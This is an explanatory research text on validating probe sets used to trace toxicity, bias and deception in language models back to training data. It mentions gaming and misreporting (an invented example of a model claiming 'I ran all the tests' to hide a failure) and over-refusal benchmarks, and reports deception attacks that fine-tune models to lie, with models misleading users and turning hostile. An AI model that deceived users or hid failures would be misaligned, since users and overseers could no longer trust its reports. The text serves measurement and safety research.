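A stricter check is to have someone else write a second probe set. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) did this for its own questions. A writer who hadn't seen the results wrote 45 new questions from the definitions of three tasks and two examples of each. The researchers replaced two that overlapped with existing questions and finalized the set before running any model on it. Estimates from the new set had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the original 181 questions. This agreement is stronger evidence of reliability than agreement between halves of one author's set, but it isn't yet evidence of validity, because two writers can share a mistaken idea of the behaviour.

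## How can one test whether a probe set measures the intended disposition?

Two probe sets that lead to the same documents have something in common, but it may not be the disposition the developer had in mind. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests. They can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but they have no agreed standard for checking a test of anxiety. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed using indirect evidence, an approach they called construct validation. A developer who wants to trace deceptiveness also lacks a standard to check against, since nobody has a verified list of the documents that made the model deceptive.

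### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They call this system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws must involve observations, so that the network makes predictions that can fail.

They illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might equally measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. The first two findings fit anxiety, and the near-zero correlation with career plans counts against ambition.

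A developer could write down similar predictions for a probe set before computing any influence scores, although this use of a nomological network has no published precedent. If the probe set measures deceptiveness, its readout should rise after the model learns to lie in situations unlike the probe examples, but stay about the same after the model learns only to write in numbered lists. The probe set's ranking of the training data should also resemble a ranking for manipulation more than one for profanity.

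These predictions depend on what the developer means by deceptiveness. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists who define "aggressiveness" differently. The first counts only open attacks, while the second also counts repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Two developers who disagree about whether flattery is deception could likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same attribution.

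When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. In an attribution, a poor approximation of the influence function would be a case of the third. A failed prediction therefore doesn't prove that the probe set is bad, and a developer should first rule out the explanations that are easier to check.

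### Too narrow or too broad

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick distinguishes two ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct reliably affects the scores, such as reading ability in a test of historical knowledge.

A probe set can omit part of the intended disposition and also include unrelated features. If all the probe examples for deception are flattering replies written as lists, they leave out lies told to hide a mistake and bring in the list format. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Adding new kinds of deception also adds their topics and typical wording, while keeping only closely matched examples may leave a single kind of deception.

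Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick gives the example of skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, swearing is irrelevant to hostility but could well be part of toxicity.

Messick also holds that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. This view fits attribution. For example, the influence scores that Paulo and colleagues carried over from one model to another may be valid for filtering data but not for identifying the documents responsible for a behaviour.

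### Must the disposition exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, set a simpler and stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

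The causal definition differs from Cronbach and Meehl's account when two properties always occur together. Suppose every hostile document in a dataset contains a lot of swearing and no other document contains any. A probe set that responds only to swearing could rank the documents exactly as a probe set for hostility would, and no comparison with other rankings of the same data could distinguish the two probe sets. Cronbach and Meehl would need new data in which hostility and swearing occur separately. Under the causal definition, the swearing probe set is already invalid as a measure of hostility, because making a document less hostile without removing the swearing wouldn't change its score.

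An influence score estimates a document's total effect on the readout. A document can make a deceptive probe answer more likely by making the model more deceptive, or by teaching it the phrase that answer begins with. The score includes both effects, but only the first involves a change in the disposition. An attribution can therefore correctly estimate a document's effect on the readout and still misidentify where the disposition came from.

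The condition that the attribute must exist is also hard to meet. If a model has one habit of flattering users and a separate habit of hiding its mistakes, it may have no general deceptiveness for a probe set to measure. Cronbach and Meehl are more lenient. They think researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct, and may keep using it while its predictions succeed.

The causal definition seems the better goal for attribution, because attribution is itself a claim about causes. Developers can also experiment on models far more freely than psychologists can on people, for example by training copies of a model to be more deceptive. But they then need another test to confirm that the copies are more deceptive, and that test needs validating too. So in practice they return to comparing several imperfect measures.

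### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out a way to make this comparison. They point out that test scores depend on both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait or because they are both questionnaires. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers have to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

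Campbell and Fiske require both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits. Discriminant evidence is needed because a test can fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else. They also describe reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones.

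One example is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their rating of a trait correlated with the word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word-association test was unreliable, but correcting for the reliability of both methods raises these figures only to between 0.18 and 0.28. Classmates' rating of a child's honesty therefore predicted their ratings of the child's other traits far better than it predicted the child's honesty score on the word-association test.

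Asking a language model to describe itself and observing how it acts are also two different methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a new questionnaire with their scores on an established personality questionnaire and with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts. Only the second comparison could have revealed a gap between self-report and behaviour. Similarly, two probe sets that both ask what a model would do can agree without either reflecting what it does.

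*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes evaluating language models with multitrait-multimethod matrices, whose methods include direct questions, paraphrases and translations. These matrices contain measurements of a model's answers, and no one has published one made from rankings of training data. The closest work is the test by Paulo and colleagues across their three groups of questions, which provides convergent evidence. But it has no probe set for a second, unrelated behaviour, so it can't show whether the rankings are specific to misalignment.

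### An invented matrix for hostility and deception

To apply the matrix to attribution, a developer could write four probe sets: hostile answers as lists, deceptive answers as lists, hostile answers as prose and deceptive answers as prose. Each probe set gives every training document an influence score. Each entry in the matrix is the rank correlation between two probe sets' scores across all the documents.

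The numbers below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities for new probe examples of the same trait and format.

| | Hostile lists | Deceptive lists | Hostile prose | Deceptive prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile lists | (0.90) | | | |
| Deceptive lists | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Hostile prose | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Deceptive prose | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a matrix by four criteria:

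1. The correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero. Here it is 0.25, which is low but, with thousands of documents, unlikely to be chance.
2. It should be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. It is, but only by 0.05.
3. It should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It is far lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.60.
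4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations whichever methods are used. Two traits have only one relation to each other, so a proper test of this needs at least three traits.

The rankings therefore depend mostly on the probes' format. If the scores are normally distributed, the rankings from hostile lists and hostile prose share about 31% of their top fifth, compared with 20% by chance, while those from hostile lists and deceptive lists share about 50%. A developer who had written only the hostile lists would have seen a reliability of 0.90 and had no evidence of this dependence on format.

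Unreliable probe sets can't explain the low agreement between formats, because dividing the correlation of 0.25 by the reliability of 0.90 raises it only to 0.28. It is also unlikely that the same documents teach both hostility and deception, as they might in emergent misalignment. If they did, hostile lists and deceptive prose should also agree well, but their correlation is only 0.20.

The methods in such a matrix should be as different as possible. If one language model wrote all four probe sets and another judged all the answers, the quirks of those two models could raise every correlation in the matrix. The matrix also covers only the traits and formats the developer thought to include. Campbell and Fiske note that researchers can never show that a measure differs from all other traits, only from those they have tested.

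### A neutral probe set as a baseline

Some features of a training document can raise its score for any probe set. Training on almost any fluent text tends to make fluent answers slightly more likely, and this effect is larger for documents with large gradients, which are often short. The same documents may then rank highly for hostility, deception and cake recipes, which would inflate all the correlations in the matrix.

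To measure this effect, the developer can add a large neutral probe set, made up of friendly, honest answers to ordinary questions in many formats. Suppose that its ranking has a correlation of 0.45 with each of the other four. A partial correlation then estimates how far two rankings A and B would still agree after removing what each shares with the neutral ranking N:

(r_AB − r_AN · r_BN) / √((1 − r_AN²)(1 − r_BN²))

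For the same trait in two formats, this gives (0.25 − 0.45²) / (1 − 0.45²), or 0.06.

| Probe sets compared | Correlation | After removing the neutral ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different format | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Different trait, same format | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different trait, different format | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Almost all the apparent agreement on hostility came from features unrelated to hostility. A second neutral set written entirely as lists would directly show the effect of the format. If its friendly, honest lists produce nearly the same document ranking as the hostile lists, the ranking depends little on hostility.

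The appendix of *EviDial* (2026), a paper on predicting depression, shows how much a baseline can matter in real data. Its correlation matrix covers nine symptoms and five protocols for judging whether each symptom can be assessed. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average reduced the first correlation only to 0.620 but eliminated the second, which fell to −0.069.

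However, subtracting each document's average over the four probe sets would be a mistake. If the four sets of scores are equally spread out, their correlations after this subtraction average roughly −1/3, whatever the probe sets contain. A separate neutral set avoids this problem. The problem also shrinks as the number of probe sets grows.

The adjustment can also remove too much, because a document with a large gradient may really have done more to make a model hostile. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a similar difficulty with tests of ability. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical factor meant to represent an ability may instead represent model size. But larger models often really are more capable, so Kearns uses a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence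 the test scores. The developer should therefore report the correlations before and after the adjustment. The difference may be small if the readout is already a contrast, like the one Paulo and colleagues used.

### How safety benchmarks perform

Many developers take probe examples from existing safety benchmarks, so it matters whether those benchmarks measure what their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to test capabilities and 39 meant to test safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the leading models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended heavily on how the models formatted their answers.

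Scores on benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed, but benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others labelled with the same concept. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers to individual questions. They predicted which questions each model would get right, assuming either that two benchmarks measured one shared ability or that each measured a separate one. Assuming separate abilities improved the predictions more for two benchmarks of the same safety concept than for two of the same capability.

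The capability benchmarks had the opposite weakness. Benchmarks for reasoning agreed with those for knowledge about as well as with each other, so there is convergent evidence for them but little discriminant evidence. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive many of these results, and suggest removing it statistically in future work, which would serve the same purpose as the neutral probe set.

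Desai and colleagues found that agreement between benchmarks often depended more on the scoring method than on the concept being measured. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-form answers. In a regression on both kinds of similarity, a shared format was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement as a shared concept (0.275 compared with 0.138). When format was reduced to whether a judge model scored the benchmark, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Using the same judge for every behaviour may therefore make probe sets agree even when they measure different dispositions.

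Over-refusal benchmarks are designed to test whether a model refuses harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. Models that scored well on one kind of benchmark tended to score badly on the other, as one would expect if the two measure different things.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (here, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found):

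F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5.

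A probe set could have the same fault. If the readout is the probability of answering "unsafe" to unsafe records, a document that makes the model call everything unsafe will get a high influence score. Subtracting the same readout for safe records would remove that effect and leave high scores for the documents that help the model tell unsafe records from safe ones.

Three of the four benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues don't consider the disagreement a fault in any of them. They conclude only that one score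 can't substitute for another. AgentHarm did have a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge.

With so few models, chance can produce strong correlations. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Such a problem would go unnoticed in many benchmark papers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks in 2025, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

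These studies compare how benchmarks rank models, not how probe sets rank documents. Two refusal benchmarks could disagree about which of 53 models is safest, yet probes drawn from them could trace one model's behaviour to the same training documents. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that a probe set measures refusal or bias just because its source benchmark is labelled that way.

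### When low agreement is not a fault

Desai and colleagues suggest that safety benchmarks may also agree weakly because safety concepts have many parts. They compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five separate signs, including heart rate and skin colour, which don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. "Bias" or "deception" could be a sum of this kind, and its parts could come from different training documents.

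When two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske allow that both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. To find out which, a developer could divide deception into flattery and hiding mistakes, and write probe sets for each in two formats. If the two rankings for each behaviour agree, but the flattery rankings differ from those for hiding mistakes, deception is probably more than one disposition in that model. If the two flattery rankings disagree, the fault more likely lies in the probe sets, or flattery itself has to be divided further.

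When a construct such as deceptiveness has several sides, the developer can trace each side separately or combine them. Averaging over all the probe examples is a valid calculation, but the weights determine how much flattery counts relative to hiding mistakes. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the result would be an index rather than a measurement of deceptiveness, because the average doesn't cause the behaviours it combines.

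A developer can excuse almost any bad result by arguing that the construct has many sides, because they can always divide the behaviour again until the remaining probe sets agree. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a construct after a failed prediction, but require them to test the new version on fresh data. A developer who divides deception after seeing a poor matrix should therefore write new probe examples for each part and check whether the division holds on them.

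## What do common probe sets for toxicity, bias and deception measure?

Most developers take their probe examples for toxicity, bias or deception from an existing benchmark, dataset or word list, and so adopt the definition of whoever compiled it. These definitions can differ a great deal, and an attribution would point to different training data depending on the definition.

### Three meanings of toxicity

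"Toxic" could describe a forum user who swears at a stranger, an assistant that explains how to break into a house, or an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine.

| What counts as toxic | Typical probe example | Training data it should surface |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting language | An insult that continues a heated forum post | Quarrels in comment sections, quoted abuse |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Step-by-step help with a burglary | Answers that comply with anything, including harmless requests |
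| Harmful advice | A confident recommendation to double a dose | Wrong advice in a polite tone |

The last column is a prediction, though the harmless lists and mathematics problems that He and colleagues found fit the second row.

The definitions can also conflict. An assistant that tells a would-be burglar "No, you idiot" is insulting but refuses to help, while one that politely lists the right tools is helping with a crime without insulting anyone. If a probe set mixes insults with compliant answers, a document that teaches rude refusals raises the readout on the insults and lowers it on the compliant answers. Its average influence may then be close to zero, even though it strongly affects both behaviours.

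### How IF-Guide looks for toxic text

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to train less toxic language models. Its probe examples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings with continuations. A classifier called Detoxify rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The roughly 20,000 continuations it rated above 0.75 became the toxic examples, and the roughly 64,000 it rated below 0.25 became the non-toxic ones. The readout is the log-probability that the model assigns to a continuation after its opening. Coalson and colleagues had also tried continuations written by the model under study, but too few were toxic, and those few were too similar to one another.

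Averaging over the toxic examples alone worked badly. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens (words and word fragments) of web text, removed the documents with the highest influence and retrained it. Removing up to a tenth of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers blame common tokens such as punctuation and "the", which are frequent in the top-ranked documents but unrelated to toxicity.

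They therefore subtracted the non-toxic examples:

φ = (mean log-probability of toxic continuations) − (mean log-probability of non-toxic continuations)

They also scored every token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They took the top 1% of tokens, kept those in documents with many high scores, added the neighbouring tokens, and stopped when they had 2% of the training data. They then trained new models with a penalty for predicting these tokens.

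The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. Each figure is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over all test prompts. ToxiGen-RoBERTa is a second classifier, designed to recognise implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

| Training | Detoxify | ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Documents that Detoxify rated toxic replaced | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 |

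IF-Guide cut toxicity to a fifth of its original level as measured by Detoxify, and to a little under half as measured by the other classifier. IF-Guide also used Detoxify to pick the probe examples, so fitting any quirk in how Detoxify scores toxicity would count as an improvement. The other classifier is the more independent check, although it also measures a different kind of toxicity.

Only part of the improvement is due to the attribution. Coalson and colleagues lowered Pythia-410M's Detoxify score from 0.57 to 0.36 by filtering the documents with Detoxify itself. The score fell to 0.30 instead when training ignored the tokens selected by attribution, and to 0.14 when training penalised them. Selecting tokens by attribution therefore worked better than filtering documents with the classifier, but the penalty made the larger difference.

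IF-Guide's probe examples represent toxicity mainly as offensive language. The continuations in the tests are at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for instructions or advice. Coalson and colleagues also tested their models on AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, but they graded the answers with the same two classifiers, which could have rated polite instructions for a burglary as harmless. A developer who wants to know why a chat model complies with harmful requests would need different probe examples and a different grading method.

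### When a classifier mistakes a dialect for toxicity

Using a classifier to select probe examples can introduce an unintended confound. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used hate-speech datasets tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label such tweets as offensive. Telling annotators which dialect a tweet was in made them less likely to call it offensive.

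An invented example shows how this could affect an attribution. Suppose a collection has 10,000 continuations in African American English and 90,000 in other varieties, and 5% of each group are toxic. A classifier flags all the toxic ones, but it also flags 5% of the harmless continuations in African American English and 1% of the other harmless ones. African American English then makes up 975 of the 6,330 flagged continuations, or 15%, but just under 10% of the unflagged ones. Subtracting the unflagged examples doesn't cancel the dialect, because the two sets contain different proportions of it. Harmless documents in African American English would therefore get higher influence scores.

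The tests in IF-Guide could easily miss such an error. A model that had learned to avoid the dialect would look less toxic to a classifier with the same bias. The fluency tests might not reveal the damage either, because Coalson and colleagues limited them to texts that Detoxify rated below 0.25, which would exclude harmless text that Detoxify misjudges. They chose classifiers trained on balanced data but acknowledge that demographic bias may remain. A more direct check would be to measure how well the retrained models predict harmless text in the dialect.

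*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) identifies a different problem with the Perspective API, a Google toxicity classifier that many benchmarks use. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, so it may be poorly suited to measuring harm from language models, which can affect people other than the reader. For example, if a model helps someone write a convincing scam, the scammer who reads the output has no reason to find it toxic, but the scam can harm its targets.

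### Tracing bias to newspaper articles

"Bias" is just as ambiguous. A model may associate a group with a trait, as when it links men with science. It may treat people unequally, for example by writing a weaker reference letter when only the applicant's name changes. Or it may be openly hostile towards a group. Probe examples for hostility would probably trace back to much the same abusive training text as probe examples for toxicity, while those for unequal treatment might trace back to real reference letters that praise men and women for different things. Probe examples for associations should trace back to texts in which the group and the trait appear together, even if every sentence in them is accurate.

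An early attribution of bias used associations. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers called a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares four lists of words. For science and the arts, the calculation is:

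g(word) = (mean cosine similarity to male words) − (mean cosine similarity to female words)

bias = (mean g of science words − mean g of arts words) / (standard deviation of g over both lists)

The bias score lies between −2 and 2, and is positive when science words are closer to male words than arts words are. It was 1.14 in embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The score is the readout, and the words are the probe examples.

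Brunet and colleagues then used an influence function to estimate how the score would change without each article. When they removed sets of articles and retrained, the estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the results. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias.

The effects of most of the 50 most influential articles made sense. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was one of those that reduced it. A few effects were puzzling. For example, a guide to events on Long Island increased the bias even though it mentioned an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group.

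But many of these articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector depends on few articles, so removing some of them can change it a lot, and every word counts equally in its list's average. A developer who replaced "astronomy" with a more common science word would therefore probably get a noticeably different set of top articles. The influence estimates would be just as accurate, and the developer could still describe the result as the origin of the newspaper's gender bias.

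### Changing the words

The choice of words can even reverse the sign of a WEAT score. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the largest possible effect size and counted as highly significant.

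Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If "door" has a g of a and "curtain" has a g of b, the standard deviation of the two numbers is half the distance between them, so

bias = (a − b) / (|a − b| / 2) = 2 or −2

The score is at its maximum even if a and b are almost the same. Longer lists avoid this problem, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that the test works properly only if the male and female words are equally common in the training text. Common words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by that length. A word with no gender association can therefore seem biased because "he" and "she" occur at different rates.

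*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) trained embeddings on tweets from different American metropolitan areas and measured how negatively each area's tweets portrayed Black people, using names to represent the group. The scores predicted several independent measures of local prejudice, as Cronbach and Meehl would expect of a valid test. But a word's frequency affected how positive it appeared in the embeddings, so the scores mostly reflected how rare Black names were in the tweets. Attributing the scores to training documents could therefore have identified documents that made a name more or less common, regardless of what they said about the people who had it. The scores' success in predicting prejudice didn't rule this out, because the frequency of the names predicted prejudice too.

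Such word lists are rarely tested against alternatives. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. They then tested whether reviews of romance novels associate women with unpleasant words more than reviews of history books and biographies do. The difference between the genres was large with some of the published lists of female words and not visible with others. One list had words like "sister" and "daughter", and another had words like "nanny" and "socialite".

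Some lists already contain the association they are supposed to detect. A list for domestic work includes "mom", so the list will be close to female words in almost any text. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for unpleasantness includes "cancer", which may simply be more common in texts about some groups than others. If the domestic list were used in an attribution, "mom" would give high scores to ordinary documents about mothers, including those in which the father does the housework.

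### Sentence pairs for stereotypes

Benchmarks for language models usually replace the word lists with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The model counts as biased if it tends to assign the stereotype a higher probability. The difference between the two log-probabilities can serve as a readout, as it did in Dai and colleagues' study of grammar. The pairs also look like the matched contrasts that an attribution needs.

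However, many of them match poorly. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) checked samples from four benchmarks for faults ranging from misspellings to sentences that express no stereotype. The table shows how many pairs had no fault, and how many had nothing worse than errors in spelling, grammar or consistency.

| Benchmark | No fault | At most basic faults |
|---|---|---|
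| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentences with a context | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, pairs that need world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, pairs that grammar can resolve | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

These faults would affect what an attribution traces. In one CrowS-Pairs example, Vince is either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". A model gives "poor" a higher probability because it fits the rest of the sentence, so the most influential documents would be those that taught the model what the word means. Another pair changes race, gender and personality at once, from a nerdy Asian man to an outgoing white woman, so nobody could tell which of the three a high-ranking document had affected. In a third pair, a character bets on either a Scottish or an American horse.

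Averaging over many pairs will cancel some of these faults, but not those that recur. CrowS-Pairs has many pairs in which only one sentence is an insult, and Blodgett and colleagues object to treating offensive language as a stereotype. A developer who averaged over such pairs would trace insults along with bias.

The benchmarks also define unbiased behaviour differently. StereoSet assumes that an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype half the time. Winogender compares a model's errors with the proportion of women in each occupation, and treats a perfect correlation as a sign of bias. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found low agreement, which suggests that newer benchmarks haven't resolved the question.

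### False, known to be false, or meant to mislead

An answer's wording alone is not enough to tell whether it is deceptive. Researchers may define deception as making false statements, statements that the model represents as false, or statements meant to give someone a false belief. The table applies these definitions to four invented answers.

| Answer | False | Represented as false by the model | Meant to mislead |
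|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake about a date | Yes | No | No |
| A liar's lines in a play | Yes | Yes | No |
| "All the tests passed", when the model has seen one fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I ran all the tests", to hide that one failed | No | No | Yes |

Probe examples that are simply false answers should lead to documents with factual errors, satire and out-of-date information. Answers that the model represents as false might lead to fiction and role play, or to conversations in which an assistant gives in to a user who is wrong. Examples meant to mislead could lead to documents about hiding mistakes, including some in which every sentence is true. These are expectations, and the definitions overlap. But a developer who used only false answers would have no probe example like the last one in the table.

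Intent is the hardest part of deception to establish. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for calling models deceptive because of behaviour that has simpler explanations. They would keep the word but ask each study to define it by something observable. They suggest, for example, counting false statements that increase a model's reward when the model has access to the correct information. This distinguishes deception from error without requiring a claim about what the model wants.

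### Actors, sarcasm and missing facts

Gupta and colleagues tested how easily a detector can confuse deception with something else. They used two linear classifiers that another team had trained to recognise deception from the activations of the open model Llama-3.3-70B. That team trained one on answers the model gave when told to lie or tell the truth, and the other on characters with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave the classifiers answers that deceived nobody, such as sarcastic remarks, replies in a game of "wrong answers only" and lines an actor was rehearsing. The classifiers flagged between 87% and 100% of these as deceptive.

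The classifiers did better when the model paraphrased or translated a lie that someone else had written, with false alarm rates below 36%, so they don't respond to every text about lying. These rates may be low partly because Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over all the words of an answer, and some answers also contained harmless comments on the translation or paraphrase. Two of the deception classifiers disagreed almost completely about the answers the model gave as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs. The one trained on characters flagged 96% of these answers, and the one trained on instructed lies flagged 4%.

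A developer who used such a classifier's direction as a readout, as in Concept Influence, might therefore find plays and jokes ranked highest. Gupta and colleagues tested only these two classifiers on one model, and warn that other detectors may do better.

A written scenario can fail to test deception because its prompt leaves out the fact that would make an answer deceptive. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of DeceptionBench's 150 scenarios (18%), at least one of the six versions had this flaw. In one scenario, the model plays a junior associate whose wealthy client wants it to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge is told that the donation never took place, but the prompt doesn't mention this, so a model that presents the certificate is doing an ordinary office task. An attribution that used this answer as a probe example would search for documents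 that teach a model to help with paperwork.

The DeceptionBench paper reported that human ratings agreed with the judge in 97.1% of cases, but this agreement does not guard against this fault if the human raters, like the judge, know the missing fact. Gupta and colleagues also criticise DeceptionBench and another benchmark, MASK, for relying on role play, which makes it hard to distinguish deceiving from following instructions. They cite Smith and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that many apparently deceptive answers may be automatic reactions to cues in the prompt.

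### Lying on request

Some researchers rule out honest mistakes by first checking that the model knows the answer. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, fine-tuned four models on 1,500 trivia questions. The 300 questions on one chosen subject, such as geography, had misleading answers, and the rest had correct ones. They counted an answer to a new question as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered that question correctly. By this measure, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave deceptive answers to 65% of questions about the chosen subject and 3% of the others.

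The check excludes questions that were too hard from the start, but it tests the original model's knowledge, and the fine-tuned model might no longer represent the correct answer as true. Asking the fine-tuned model to use the same fact in another task, or to say whether its own answer was right, would help to distinguish a model that lies about geography from one that has become bad at it. This distinction matters a great deal if the developer calls the source of the wrong answers the origin of the model's deceptiveness, and less if the developer only wants to find that source.

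Vaugrante and colleagues also told several models to deceive, then asked a related question later in the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B gave a misleading first answer in about 98% of cases, but it and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro misled the user a second time in only 7–8% of cases. OpenAI's o1, when the instruction was in the system prompt, misled the user again in 91% of cases. A probe set of first answers alone would make Llama look more deceptive than o1, since o1 complied with the instruction only 71% of the time.

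Such examples pose another problem for attribution, because a document can make the answer more likely just by teaching the model to follow instructions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it obeyed so literally that it announced it would deceive the user, gave a wrong sum and then gave the right one. The wrong sum is a false statement that the model clearly represents as false, but it could hardly mislead anyone.

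### Can false trivia make a model toxic?

Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions and then tested them for toxicity. They gave each model 150 provocative prompts, collected ten answers per prompt, and kept the answer that the Perspective API rated most toxic. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. When asked to comment on the importance of feminism, one fine-tuned model replied that men are superior to women.

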